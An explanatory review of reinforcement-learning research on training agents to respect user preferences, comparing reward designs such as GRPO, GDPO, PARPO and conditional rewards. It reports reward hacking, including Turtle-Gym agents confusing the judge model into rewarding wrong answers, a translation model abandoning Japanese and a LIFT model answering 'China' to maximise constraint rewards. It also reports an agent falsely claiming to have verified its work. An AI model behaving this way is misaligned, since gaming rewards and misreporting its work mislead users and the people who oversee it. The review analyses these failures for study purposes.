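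Sun and colleagues suggest that the question reward helps the agent solve tasks, because an agent trained without it asks difficult questions instead of asking about what is blocking it. Comparing the full method with the run without the question reward supports this on both tasks. The task-only result fits this explanation less well, because that agent asked poor questions and still had the highest score on the software task.

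The RLVP experiments raised the concern that an agent could avoid a penalty for badly worded questions by asking none. In UserVille, the trained agent still asked at least one question on every vague software request. Information was valuable on these requests, so the task reward gave the agent a reason to keep asking. It rarely asked questions on precise requests.

However, the adherence score works badly for users who want no questions. It includes only sessions with at least one question, so it counts the agent's violations of this preference but leaves out every session in which the agent obeys it. A developer who copies this metric should score that preference separately, over all sessions.

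### Preferences that training never rewarded

The eight held-out preferences concern the form or content of a question. Users want it in Italian, in at least five languages, in capital letters, without commas, in JSON, with a joke, with at least three lines of code or text, or in exactly three sentences. The reward never depended on any of these preferences, but Sun and colleagues report that adherence to all eight improved during training with the full reward.

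JSON adherence had almost no room to rise, so there the full reward preserved a habit more than it improved one.

The reward must therefore have taught the agent something more general than 12 separate rules, possibly because some of the training preferences conflict. The agent could not satisfy all users with one style, so it had to learn to base its way of asking on the prompt, which would also help it follow a new instruction about JSON. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation. A test could train an agent with only compatible preferences, such as one question at a time and concise questions, and measure whether adherence to the held-out preferences drops.

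The test covers a fairly narrow kind of transfer. The held-out preferences are new, but like most of the training preferences, they are explicit instructions about questions. None of them concerns other parts of the agent's work, such as the length of its final report or how often it gives updates, and none has to be inferred from the user's earlier behaviour. Good adherence to the JSON preference is therefore weak evidence that the agent would follow these other kinds of preference.

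Sun and colleagues also tested the agent on a harder version of the software task, in which it has to edit the code and pass unit tests. Training had covered only finding the right functions. On 100 vague requests, task success rose from 29% to about 36%, and the average number of questions rose from 0.10 to 1.8. The increase in questions is clear, but the gain of seven tasks is close to the difference that chance would typically produce between two independent sets of 100.

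### Other user simulators

GPT-5-Nano simulated the user throughout training, so the agent could have learned what suits that model. Sun and colleagues therefore tested the trained agent on the software task with four other simulators.

| Simulator in the test | Task score | Low-effort sessions | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 56.66 | 85.55 | 83.73 |
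| GPT-5 | 58.06 | 89.45 | 83.25 |
| GPT-4o | 54.66 | 74.85 | 92.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.65 | 86.90 | 95.88 |

The task score barely changed. Adherence varied more, from 83% to 96%, but stayed high with every simulator. If the agent had mainly learned to exploit errors in GPT-5-Nano's judgements, its adherence should have fallen much further when another model did the judging.

The same model answers the agent's questions and judges them, so changing the simulator changes both the answers and the judging. GPT-5 may have given a lower adherence score because it judges more strictly, or because its answers led to different conversations. To separate these explanations, a researcher could save the sessions run with one simulator and have all five models judge them.

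The untrained agent's scores with the other four simulators would also help, since the table alone doesn't show how much of the improvement carried over to them. All five simulators come from OpenAI, so they may share some behaviors not found in people.

### The study with 33 participants

Sun and colleagues then had 33 people work with three agents on software problems. The agent trained with the full reward received an average overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5.

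People seem to have noticed an improvement, but the sample is small. If each agent had 33 independent ratings with a standard deviation of one point, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.25, compared with the 0.30 gain over the untrained model. The gap of 0.04 between the trained agent and GPT-5 is too small to rank them.

In software sessions where the agent asked a question, GPT-5 followed the simulated user's preference only 13% of the time, while the trained agent did so 89% of the time. But people rated the two agents about equally. They may have cared more about finding the bug than about how the agent asked its questions, or the simulation may exaggerate the difference in adherence.

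The participants' comments also suggest that 89% is too optimistic for real users. They found that the trained agent often asked clarifying questions and in many cases followed strict preferences, such as for multiple-choice or two-sentence questions. But they also complained that it followed preferences inconsistently. Some questions were too general, some were in the wrong format, and some repeated earlier ones. They described the untrained model as worse because it frequently ignored explicit preferences.

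One complaint points to a possible gap in the simulation. When a user could not provide the details the agent requested, it sometimes went round in circles. The simulated user can answer many questions from the full task description, while a person who reports a bug may know little more than the error message. If the agent seldom met such a user in training, it had little opportunity to learn when to stop asking. (This is an inference from how the simulator works.)

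Participants also reported that the trained agent claimed to have verified its work when the tests could not run. The training task limited the agent to read-only actions, and none of the three reward terms depends on whether such claims are accurate. Participants had a similar complaint about the untrained model, so there is no evidence that training caused the problem.

### Behavioral Agentic Optimization

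UserVille's question penalties depend on how much effort a question takes. A simpler design would subtract a fixed amount whenever the agent involves the user. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, tested that design and found that it worked poorly. They started with the objective

task reward − w × number of user-involved actions

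and tried three values of w. Higher values reduced the burden on the user but could also lower task performance, because the agent explored less. The preliminary runs in UserVille had a similar problem when penalties alone removed most of the good questions.

The two experiments count different things, though. In Yao and colleagues' tasks, agents solve puzzles in at most 15 turns, and a user-involved action means submitting an answer for the user to check. Searches and requests for clues count as interaction with the environment. The measure therefore does not cover clarifying questions of the kind in UserVille.

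Their method, Behavioral Agentic Optimization (BAO), sets w to zero. It first trains the model on demonstrations written by GPT-4o, which show the agent keeping track of its hypotheses and planning its remaining turns. Reinforcement learning follows, with two penalties:

- The agent loses a fixed amount when it submits an answer directly after submitting another one.
- If the agent fails and stops early, every turn it took carries a penalty. The total is proportional to the number of turns left unused.

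The first penalty discourages guessing, and the second discourages the agent from using up its token budget on long reasoning before it has gathered enough information.

BAO also assigns credit by turn. Each turn's credit is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the session, minus the group's average total, divided by the standard deviation. A penalty for a hasty answer therefore lowers the credit for that turn and the turns before it, but not for later ones. In UserVille, the same penalty would lower the credit for the whole session.

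The results for the larger model, Qwen3-4B, clearly show the effect of the penalties. Both versions in the table learned from the demonstrations first.

| Task | Score without penalties | Score with penalties | User-involved actions without penalties | User-involved actions with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function-Gym | 0.72 | 0.69 | 38% | 21% |
| Telepathy-Gym | 0.56 | 0.66 | 53% | 19% |
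| Turtle-Gym | 0.08 | 0.11 | 87% | 29% |

The penalties reduced the share of user-involved actions by 43% to 66%. The task scores changed much less, and some of the differences are probably noise. On Function-Gym, for example, the scores appear to correspond to 56 and 54 solved tasks out of 78. The demonstrations also contributed, as the Function-Gym score was only 0.47 with the penalties but without the demonstrations.

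Yao and colleagues also varied the size of each penalty by a factor of ten and reported that performance stayed stable. This is a stronger test of the coefficients than the on-and-off comparison in UserVille.

Results on Turtle-Gym show what can go wrong when the model that judges the agent is easy to mislead. Qwen3-8B played the user and assigned rewards during training, and GPT-4o replaced it for the test. Some agents learned to give long answers that confused Qwen3-8B into revealing the solution or rewarding a wrong answer. An agent trained with an earlier method, UserRL, kept only 15% of its training reward in the test, while the BAO agent kept 58%. The agent trained in UserVille was less affected by a change of simulator, though its users and tasks were very different from those in Turtle-Gym.

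BAO has no term for a user's stated preferences, so its results don't directly measure preference adherence. A fixed rule about when to involve the user could also conflict with some preferences. If a user asks to check every intermediate answer, an agent that complies loses reward for submitting two answers in a row. A developer using this penalty with many users would have to switch it off for those who prefer frequent checks.

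## Adding rewards together without losing one of them

UserVille adds its task, question and preference terms into a single reward before GRPO compares the rollouts. Developers often train on several rewards this way, and it worked in UserVille. But GRPO uses only the total, which it then rescales, so a preference reward can be present in every session and still have little influence on training.

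### Two rollouts and two goals

Suppose an agent earns 1 for solving the task and 1 for following the user's preference, and the algorithm compares two rollouts at a time. The first rollout achieves neither goal and the second only solves the task. Their totals are 0 and 1, and the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1.

Now suppose the second rollout also follows the preference. The totals become 0 and 2, but the mean and standard deviation both rise to 1, so the advantages are again −1 and +1. The second rollout gets no extra credit for achieving two goals instead of one.

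Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use this example to argue for a different order of operations. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), has three steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Add up the results for each rollout.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch, and divide by their standard deviation.

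With one task reward and one preference reward, the first two steps give

A = (r_task − mean of r_task) / (SD of r_task) + (r_pref − mean of r_pref) / (SD of r_pref)

where SD is the standard deviation within the group. If all rollouts in the group earn the same value of one reward, that reward contributes zero.

| First rollout | Second rollout | Totals | GRPO | GDPO before step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
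| neither goal | task only | 0, 1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| neither goal | task and preference | 0, 2 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| task only | task and preference | 1, 2 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| task only | preference only | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The third step shrinks all the numbers but keeps their proportions. If a batch contained only the first two groups in the table, the advantages would end up at ±0.63 and ±1.26. (Liu and colleagues print ±0.71 and ±1.41 for the values before step 3, because their standard deviation divides by one less than the number of rollouts.)

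In the last row, GDPO gives no signal either. One rollout solved the task, the other followed the preference, and with equal weights the two advantages cancel out. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues more generally that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting goals can still interfere with each other.

### A small penalty next to a large task reward

The first two rows of the table concern how much one group counts compared with another. Within a group, GRPO still ranks the rollouts by their total rewards, which causes a different problem when the preference reward is much smaller than the task reward.

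Take four rollouts for a user who wants concise questions, with UserVille's penalty of 0.1 for a long one. (The example leaves out the bonuses and the clipping.)

| Rollout | Task | Question | Reward | GRPO | GDPO before step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | concise | 1.0 | +1.09 | +2 |
| B | solved | long | 0.9 | +0.90 | 0 |
| C | failed | concise | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| D | failed | long | −0.1 | −1.09 | −2 |

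Under GRPO, the two solved rollouts have a combined advantage of about +2.0, and the two concise ones only +0.2. Training therefore pushes ten times as hard towards solving the task as towards asking concise questions, which matches the ratio of the two rewards. Under GDPO, both combined advantages are +2.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already proposed normalising each reward separately, without GDPO's batch step. They prove that, with very large groups and unrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the GRPO advantage is

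SD of that reward / SD of the total reward

For the four rollouts above, the correlation is 0.995 for the task reward and 0.10 for the preference reward. With separate normalisation, both are 0.71.

They trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, adding together a reward for accuracy and a reward for readability. The readability score varied more between translations, so it dominated the GRPO advantage. A small Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability.

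An LLM judge that played no part in training compared each trained model's translations with the untrained model's. It chose the GRPO-trained Llama model's translations 35.6% of the time and those of the model trained with separate normalisation 68.8% of the time. With two other starting models, however, the versions trained with GRPO on the summed reward still beat the untrained ones, although those trained with separate normalisation did better.

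Adding rewards together also loses information about how a rollout earned its total. A rollout with a task score of 0.9 and a 0.1 penalty for one violation has the same total as one with a task score of 0.8 and no violations. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO must give two such rollouts the same advantage, whereas normalising each reward separately generally does not.

### The tool-calling experiment

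Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on a task where a model chooses tools and fills in their arguments. The reward for correctness ranged from −3 to 3. The reward for format was 1 if the output had all the required fields in the right order, and 0 otherwise. They trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four rollouts per question, and repeated each setting five times. The table gives average scores on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use.

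| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO on the sum | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without division by the SD | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | none | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO on the sum | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO had a higher average than GRPO in every comparison. It raised the rate of correct format by about four points more than GRPO for the smaller model and by less than one point more for the larger. Most of the improvement in format came from having a format reward at all, since ordinary GRPO trained on the summed rewards had already raised the rate from 4.74% to 76.33%.

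The version without division by the standard deviation failed completely on format. An average of 0% over five runs means that every run failed, although the format reward was part of the sum throughout. One possible reason is the difference in scale. When four rollouts are equally correct and differ only in format, GRPO enlarges that difference to full size. Without the division, the difference stays small next to groups whose correctness scores lie up to 6 points apart. (This explanation is an inference from the formulas. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training.)

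A later comparison by another group found less benefit from GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of a Qwen coding model on a sum of seven rewards, including ones for format, passing all tests and fast execution. On average across four coding benchmarks, GDPO scored within 0.2 points of GRPO at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest.

Hu and colleagues' method, CorrGRPO, had the highest average at every size. It divides the summed reward by a number based on the correlations between the rewards. Every rollout in a group gets the same divisor, so CorrGRPO changes how much the group counts but not the balance between the rewards within it. In the example with concise questions, the preference would still have a tenth of the task's influence.

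### The choice of weights

Separate normalisation removes the original size of a penalty. In the four-rollout example, a penalty of 0.5 for a long question would produce the same GDPO advantages as a penalty of 0.1. A developer who wants the task to matter more than the preference has to express this with a weight on each normalised advantage:

A = w_task × A_task + w_pref × A_pref

With a task weight of 1 and a preference weight of 0.1, GDPO's four advantages become +1.1, +0.9, −0.9 and −1.1, almost exactly what GRPO gave for the sum. So for this group, using GDPO instead of GRPO amounts to choosing different weights.

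UserVille's penalties reflect how serious each violation is, with 1 for asking a question of a user who wants none and 0.1 for asking a long question. If a developer normalised the preference reward separately and gave it one fixed weight, a single violation of either preference would produce the same advantage in an otherwise identical group. The developer would need a separate weight for each preference to keep the distinction.

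Separate normalisation also penalises rare violations heavily. Suppose four of eight rollouts solve the task, and the only rollout that violates the preference is one of those four.

| Rollouts | GRPO with a penalty of 0.1 | GDPO with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| three solved, compliant | +1.05 | +1.38 |
| one solved, violating | +0.84 | −1.65 |
| four failed, compliant | −1.00 | −0.62 |

GDPO discourages the violating solution more strongly than the failures. This might help to preserve a habit, because the violation gets a strong negative signal while it is still rare. But it also means that training discourages a correct bug fix because of one long question. In this group, the violating solution ranks above the failures only if the preference weight is below about 0.66, and training reinforces it only if the weight is below about 0.38. (These thresholds follow from the formula and apply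 before the batch step, with a task weight of 1.)

Changing a reward's weight does not always have the effect a developer expects. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. When they lowered its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of answers over the limit hardly changed, and rose clearly only at 0.25. They advise making the weights differ enough to offset the difference in difficulty, or making the easier reward conditional on the harder one.

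In the conditional version, an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. The table gives the results on AIME, where the untrained model solved 55.4% of the problems and wrote overlong answers 85.6% of the time.

| Length reward | Training | Accuracy | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| for any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| only if the answer is correct | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
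| | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the unconditional reward, both methods made the answers short but reduced accuracy. With the condition, GRPO still left accuracy about two points below the untrained model's, while GDPO raised it slightly above. But both models broke the length limit more often than without the condition. Changing the weight also had a more predictable effect with the condition.

For a user's preference, this condition would mean that the agent earns credit for compliance only in sessions where it solves the task. That suits a developer who puts the task first. It would work poorly on tasks like UserVille's web research, where most sessions fail, because compliance in those sessions would earn nothing. (An all-or-nothing reward, which pays only if the agent both solves the task and complies, has the same weakness.)

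The best weight may also change during training. In the mathematics experiment, the model reached almost the full length score within about 100 steps, while correctness got worse at first. *SAW* (2026) describes the opposite order for tool calling, where correctness levelled off quickly while the format score was still changing. The paper proposes weights that change with the stage of training.

### PARPO and the user's own history

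GDPO compares a rollout's preference reward only with those of other rollouts in the same group. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces personalized anchor reward-decoupled policy optimization (PARPO), which also takes into account the agent's past scores with the same user. The "anchor" is a running record of each user's preference rewards.

The task advantage is the usual one, computed from the task reward alone. For the preference advantage, PARPO stores a running mean m and a running variance v for each user. After each batch, it updates the mean as follows:

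new m = ρ × old m + (1 − ρ) × mean preference reward in this batch

The number ρ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how slowly the record changes. The variance follows the same rule. PARPO then sets a baseline b, which is the higher of two values:

b = max(group's mean preference reward, m − γ√v)

The second value is a floor somewhat below the user's usual score, and γ determines how far below. The preference advantage and the total are

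A_pref = (r_pref − b) / √v

A_total = w_task × A_task + w_pref × A_pref

Suppose one user usually scores generously and another usually scores harshly. The agent earns a preference reward of 0.6 from each, and γ is 1.

| | Generous user | Harsh user |
|---|---|---|
| Running mean | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Running standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Floor | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Mean of the current group | 0.6 | 0.4 |
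| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Advantage of a rollout that scores 0.6 | −1 | +2 |

A score of 0.6 is poor from the generous user and very good from the harsh one, so it gets a low advantage in the first case and a high one in the second. If the algorithm instead compared both users' rollouts with their joint mean of 0.5, it would treat the two scores as equally good.

Ordinary GRPO makes this mistake only if a group mixes users. Zhang and colleagues argue that it pools rewards across users, but GRPO normally compares rollouts for a single prompt. If that prompt contains the user's profile, the group's mean reward is already specific to that user.

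The floor has another effect that could be useful against decay. Suppose a user's running mean is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the agent now violates the preference in every rollout and scores 0 each time. GRPO and GDPO get no preference signal from this group, because the rollouts are all alike. PARPO's floor is 0.7, so every rollout gets a preference advantage of −3.5. The signal would weaken as the record adjusted to the decline. If ρ were 0.9, ten more batches of zeros would lower the running mean from 0.9 to 0.31. (This is an inference from the formulas, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it.)

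### Results with PARPO

Zhang and colleagues tested PARPO on two benchmarks, as part of a larger system that also has a memory of useful skills and a learned model of each user's preferences. In ETAPP, an assistant with access to calendars, email, shopping and other tools serves 16 invented users. An LLM judge scores personalisation from 0 to 5, and the overall score combines this with scores for procedure and initiative. In SJAgent, the assistant advises merchants on a Chinese e-commerce platform. The judge gives a score from 0 to 4 for how well the advice matches the merchant's profile, and also scores four other criteria.

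The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. SkillRL, which learns reusable skills from earlier sessions, was the strongest competing method overall.

| | GRPO | SkillRL | PARPO system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETAPP, overall (0 to 1) | 0.673 | 0.741 | 0.771 |
| ETAPP, personalisation (0 to 5) | 3.50 | 4.03 | 4.23 |
| E-commerce, overall (0 to 1) | 0.659 | 0.763 | 0.811 |
| E-commerce, profile match (0 to 4) | 2.52 | 2.85 | 2.90 |

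Personalisation improved along with the overall score on ETAPP, but on the e-commerce task, the criterion closest to a user preference improved little. GiGPO, another reinforcement learning method, scored 2.89 on that criterion, almost the same as the PARPO system. The PARPO system's lead on this task came mainly from better use of evidence, business reasoning and market analysis.

These comparisons involve the whole system, so they do not show how much PARPO itself contributed. The researchers therefore removed or replaced one part at a time and retested Qwen3-4B on ETAPP.

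| Version | Personalisation | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| full system | 4.23 | 0.771 |
| GRPO in place of PARPO | 3.93 | 0.723 |
| separate rewards without the user's history, as in GDPO | 3.90 | 0.725 |
| no preference reward | 3.75 | 0.721 |
| no task reward | 3.77 | 0.720 |
| no learned preference model | 4.00 | 0.760 |
| no skill memory | 3.66 | 0.701 |

Assuming the GRPO version kept the preference reward, that reward had little effect under GRPO, raising personalisation by only 0.18 points, compared with 0.48 under PARPO. Separate normalisation alone did not help, since the GDPO-like version scored about the same as GRPO. Only the version with the user's history did clearly better.

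The ablations should be read with caution, though. Removing the whole preference model lowered the overall score by 0.010, but removing only the part that represents the user's own interests lowered it by 0.052. Either an incomplete preference model is worse than none, or the scores vary considerably between runs. Zhang and colleagues also don't report the two weights, so it is unclear how much of PARPO's advantage came from the choice of weights.

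In a separate comparison without the skill memory or the learned preference model, PARPO again scored higher than GRPO and two other methods. Fifteen experts also rated answers to 20 ETAPP tasks without knowing which system had written them. They rated the PARPO system highest on average, with the largest lead on relevance to the user.

### AgentLTL, a weighted sum that worked

A plain weighted sum can be enough. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, trained an agent to follow procedures, such as calling tools in a given order or processing every item in a list. They wrote the rules in a form of temporal logic, which lets a program check statements like "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". The compliance score is

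1 − (total weight of violated rules / total weight of all rules)

so an agent that breaks one minor rule loses only a little. The reward for each rollout was

0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × correct answer + 0.25 × similarity to the reference sequence of tool calls

All three terms run from 0 to 1. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO on 300 examples, using 16 rollouts per prompt. During training, average compliance rose from 0.511 to 0.770 and the average correctness reward from 0.296 to 0.728. The correctness reward gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, so the share of correct answers was somewhat lower than the average reward. If every wrong answer was in the right format, that share rose from about 22% to 70%.

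The improvement also appeared on tasks that were not in the training set.

| Test tasks | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained patterns with new values (83) | 0.564 | 0.850 | 4.8% | 67.5% |
| unseen patterns (39) | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| unseen tool names (39) | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| full benchmark (360) | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

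The conditions suited adding the rewards together. The rewards had the same scale, and compliance had the largest weight, so the correctness reward could not easily dominate it. The goals also supported each other, because the tools performed fixed arithmetic operations and the agent reached the right answer by carrying out the procedure correctly. By contrast, following a user's preference for questions in JSON does not help an agent fix a bug.

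Elkoussy and Perez did not train a comparison model on correct answers alone. Such a model might also have become more compliant, because following the procedure leads to the answer. The experiment therefore does not show how much the compliance reward added. It also covers only one small model and synthetic tools.

### Learning a preference and keeping one

The experiments on GDPO, PARPO and AgentLTL tested whether an agent can learn several goals at once, not whether it keeps a preference it already follows. In the GDPO experiment, the smaller model initially used the correct format in under 5% of its outputs, and the AgentLTL model started with a compliance score of about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues compared final personalisation scores and did not track an established habit through training.

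In the experiments that did prevent decay, Sun and colleagues simply added the preference reward to the other terms, and DeepSeek-AI did the same with its language-consistency reward. Preventing decay therefore does not require normalising each reward separately. Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment comes closest to showing that separate normalisation can help. The Llama model could write Japanese before training, stopped doing so under a summed reward, and kept doing so when the researchers normalised each reward separately. But writing Japanese was part of the task, so the result does not directly concern a user preference.

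A direct test would train an agent that already asks its questions in JSON, with a penalty of 0.1 for each question in another format. One set of runs would use the summed reward and another would normalise the two rewards separately, with several random seeds for each. If adherence fell only with the summed reward, the penalty's small size would be the likely cause. Repeating the summed-reward runs with a larger penalty could then show whether the developer needs a new algorithm or only a different weight.

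## Making compliance a condition of reward, and how constraint rewards are gamed

A developer can avoid weighing task success against user preferences by rewarding success only when the agent follows those preferences. Under this conditional reward, a rollout receives 1 if it solves the task and follows every stated preference, and 0 otherwise. A single violation removes the whole reward, so a large task reward can no longer outweigh a small penalty.

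In the earlier example with four rollouts, only A both solved the task and asked in JSON, so it would get an advantage of +1.73 and the other three would get −0.58 each. The two JSON rollouts would have a combined advantage of +1.15 and the two plain-text ones −1.15, so training would favour the format. But B, which fixed the bug but asked in plain text, would get the same advantage as D, which neither fixed the bug nor asked in JSON.

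### Coding agents that earned no reward

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models that the company Poolside trained for long coding tasks. The system message of such an agent, a text placed before the conversation, can restrict its tools, fix its output format or give it a persona. According to Poolside, reinforcement learning without explicit training in instruction following tends to make a model forget these constraints. Over half of the agentic tasks then earned no reward because the model broke a constraint before its code was evaluated.

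This is close to the UserVille result, and it comes from Poolside, which trains much larger models. But Poolside gives no scores from before and after such training.

The account is also hard to reconcile with the reward that Poolside publishes. A malformed tool call or an early exit earns −0.1, and a timeout earns 0. Otherwise the task's own tests decide between 1 and 0, with a small extra penalty for steps that cause tool errors. None of these checks looks at the system message. Poolside may have used a different reward when it saw the problem, or breaking the constraints may have made the tasks fail. (Both are guesses.)

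Poolside's remedy comes before reinforcement learning, during supervised fine-tuning:

1. A language model writes behavioural requirements that fit a given software task.
2. Poolside adds them to the system message.
3. A teacher model produces a demonstration that solves the task and obeys the requirements.
4. The agent learns by imitating such demonstrations.

Poolside also built an LLM judge that splits a system message into separate requirements and scores the agent on each. To compare versions of the training data, the company added requirements to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and measured the share of tasks solved separately from how well the agent followed the requirements. Poolside says these experiments helped it improve both, but gives no figures. It also doesn't report how well the agent followed the requirements after reinforcement learning, so it is unclear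 whether the demonstrations prevented forgetting or only gave the agent a better start.

### The cost in a group of eight

Suppose an agent solves 30% of its tasks and complies in 30% of its rollouts, and the two are independent. If the reward requires both, only 9% of rollouts receive it, and a group of eight has a 53% chance (1 − 0.91⁸) of containing at least one rewarded rollout. If the reward depended on task success alone, that chance would be 94% (1 − 0.7⁸).

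In the remaining 47% of groups, every rollout earns 0, so eight long sessions give GRPO no training signal. The share of groups wasted this way depends heavily on how often the agent already complies.

| Compliance | Rollouts that earn the reward | Groups of eight with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 11% |
| 30% | 9% | 53% |
| 60% | 18% | 80% |
| 90% | 27% | 92% |
| 100% | 30% | 94% |

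Demonstrations help because they raise compliance before reinforcement learning begins. If an agent already asks nearly all its questions in JSON, making reward conditional on that format would remove almost no training signal. A conditional reward therefore loses less signal when it preserves a habit than when it teaches a new one.

Filtering can make the loss permanent. Poolside drops tasks that its initial model never solved in earlier attempts. If a developer applied the same filter with a conditional reward and eight attempts per task, it would discard 47% of the tasks in this example, compared with 6% under a task-only reward. The agent can solve many of the tasks that would be discarded.

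The condition also makes the preference signal weaker on harder tasks. The formula for log-odds uses the average reward of complying rollouts minus that of violating ones. Under the condition, a violating rollout always earns 0 and a complying one earns 1 only if it solves the task, so this difference equals the solve rate. The difference is 0.3 in this example but would be 0.05 for an agent that solves one task in twenty.

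Partial credit removes this dependence. If solving the task and complying each earn 0.5, complying earns 0.5 more than violating at any solve rate. More than 99% of groups would also contain at least two different rewards. But an agent can then earn 0.5 by complying without doing the work, which brings back the inaction trap.

The self-judging method in *Soft-SVeRL* scores each response against a checklist of requirements. A response that passes every item earns 1. Any other response earns the share of items it passed, multiplied by a scale factor. If that factor were 0.2, a response that passed two of three items would earn about 0.13. Incomplete responses earn more when they pass more items, but they all earn much less than a complete one.

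*Soft-SVeRL* also analyses how partial credit affects the noise in a judge's scores. The variance of a single pass-or-fail verdict can be as high as 0.25. If the judge's errors on different checklist items are independent, the average of K verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K), or 0.05 for five items. However, averaging over more items does not correct a judge that regularly approves unmet requirements.

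### Rufus-Air: every criterion must pass

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. In one stage, which covers only instruction following, a response earns a positive reward only if it passes every criterion attached to the prompt.

The training data consists of 14,000 single prompts and 13,000 conversations. Each prompt has two to six constraints that programs check, such as a word limit for every paragraph. The conversations average 6.1 turns, and in them a language model plays a difficult user who adds instructions, revises earlier ones and introduces distractions.

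Programs check some of the criteria for the conversations, and an LLM judge checks the rest. One criterion is whether the response avoids recommending shellfish dishes after the user mentioned a shellfish allergy in the first turn. This is much closer to a user preference than a ban on commas is, since the model has to remember the allergy and take it into account when answering a later request.

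Chang and colleagues chose the prompts so that groups would usually contain both successes and failures. They removed prompts that a teacher model could not satisfy in four attempts and those that their own model satisfied more than 80% of the time. They also sampled 16 responses per prompt. At a success rate of 9%, a group of 16 contains at least one success 78% of the time, compared with 53% for a group of eight.

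| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | written constraints | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | less familiar constraints | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| Multi-challenge | instructions across several turns | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| AdvancedIF | complex instructions and system messages | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| GPQA | science questions | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 87.6 | 86.4 |

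Instruction following improved on all four benchmarks, with the largest gain in multi-turn conversations. The AIME score fell by the equivalent of less than one of its 30 problems. The results show that an all-or-nothing reward can work, but not whether it works better than partial credit, which Chang and colleagues do not report testing.

The previous stage trained the model on programming problems and rewarded only code that passed its tests. There is no sign that this lowered compliance with written constraints. The model scored 88.3 on IFEval and 57.8 on IFBench after supervised fine-tuning, and 90.5 and 63.8 after reinforcement learning on reasoning and then on coding.

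These scores cover both stages together, so one stage could have lowered compliance while the other raised it. The rewards also enforced a few format instructions indirectly. For instance, the program that scored the code looked for it in a marked Python block, as the system message required. The team did not measure multi-turn instruction following before these stages, so the low score of 31.1 could reflect a loss during training or a weakness the model already had.

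Compliance with written constraints also stayed high through two later stages that trained the model as an agent and rewarded only task success. IFEval rose from 94.7 to 96.2 in the first stage and fell to 95.7 in the second. These results are evidence against the idea that task-only rewards weaken instruction following in general. But IFEval tests single responses, and an agent could do well on it while ignoring a user's preferences about the questions it asks midway through a long session.

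### A reward that ignores the content of the answer

A developer can also make the opposite mistake and reward only the constraints. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a dataset published with IFBench. Its prompts combine a request with constraints on words and formatting. A program gives a reward of 1 if the response meets every constraint and 1/256 if it doesn't, without checking whether the response answers the request.

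The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum of 1. At the end of training, 38% of responses were under 30 words long and earned a high reward.

For one prompt, the model had to write a chapter of an alternate history of the Chinese revolution of 1911, using no word more than four times. It answered "China" and received full reward. A short answer has few chances to repeat a word too often, and a longer one earns no extra reward. For another prompt, the model had to find the number of solutions to an equation and include quotations nested three levels deep. It counted upwards inside nested quotation marks and never solved the problem.

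An agent could similarly exploit a reward for asking questions in JSON by sending the user an empty pair of brackets. In UserVille, the task reward gives the agent a reason to include a useful question.

The IFTrain model's score on IFBench, the benchmark most similar to the training data, rose from 27.0% to 43.0% in the first 180 steps. A developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

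### How LIFT's constraints differ

Goldstein and colleagues built a training dataset, LIFT-Train, in which the model must write a document on a given topic. In most tasks, the prompt includes an outline and each constraint applies to one section. In one example, the section on the history of the ice hockey world championships must trace the tournament's origins, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German.

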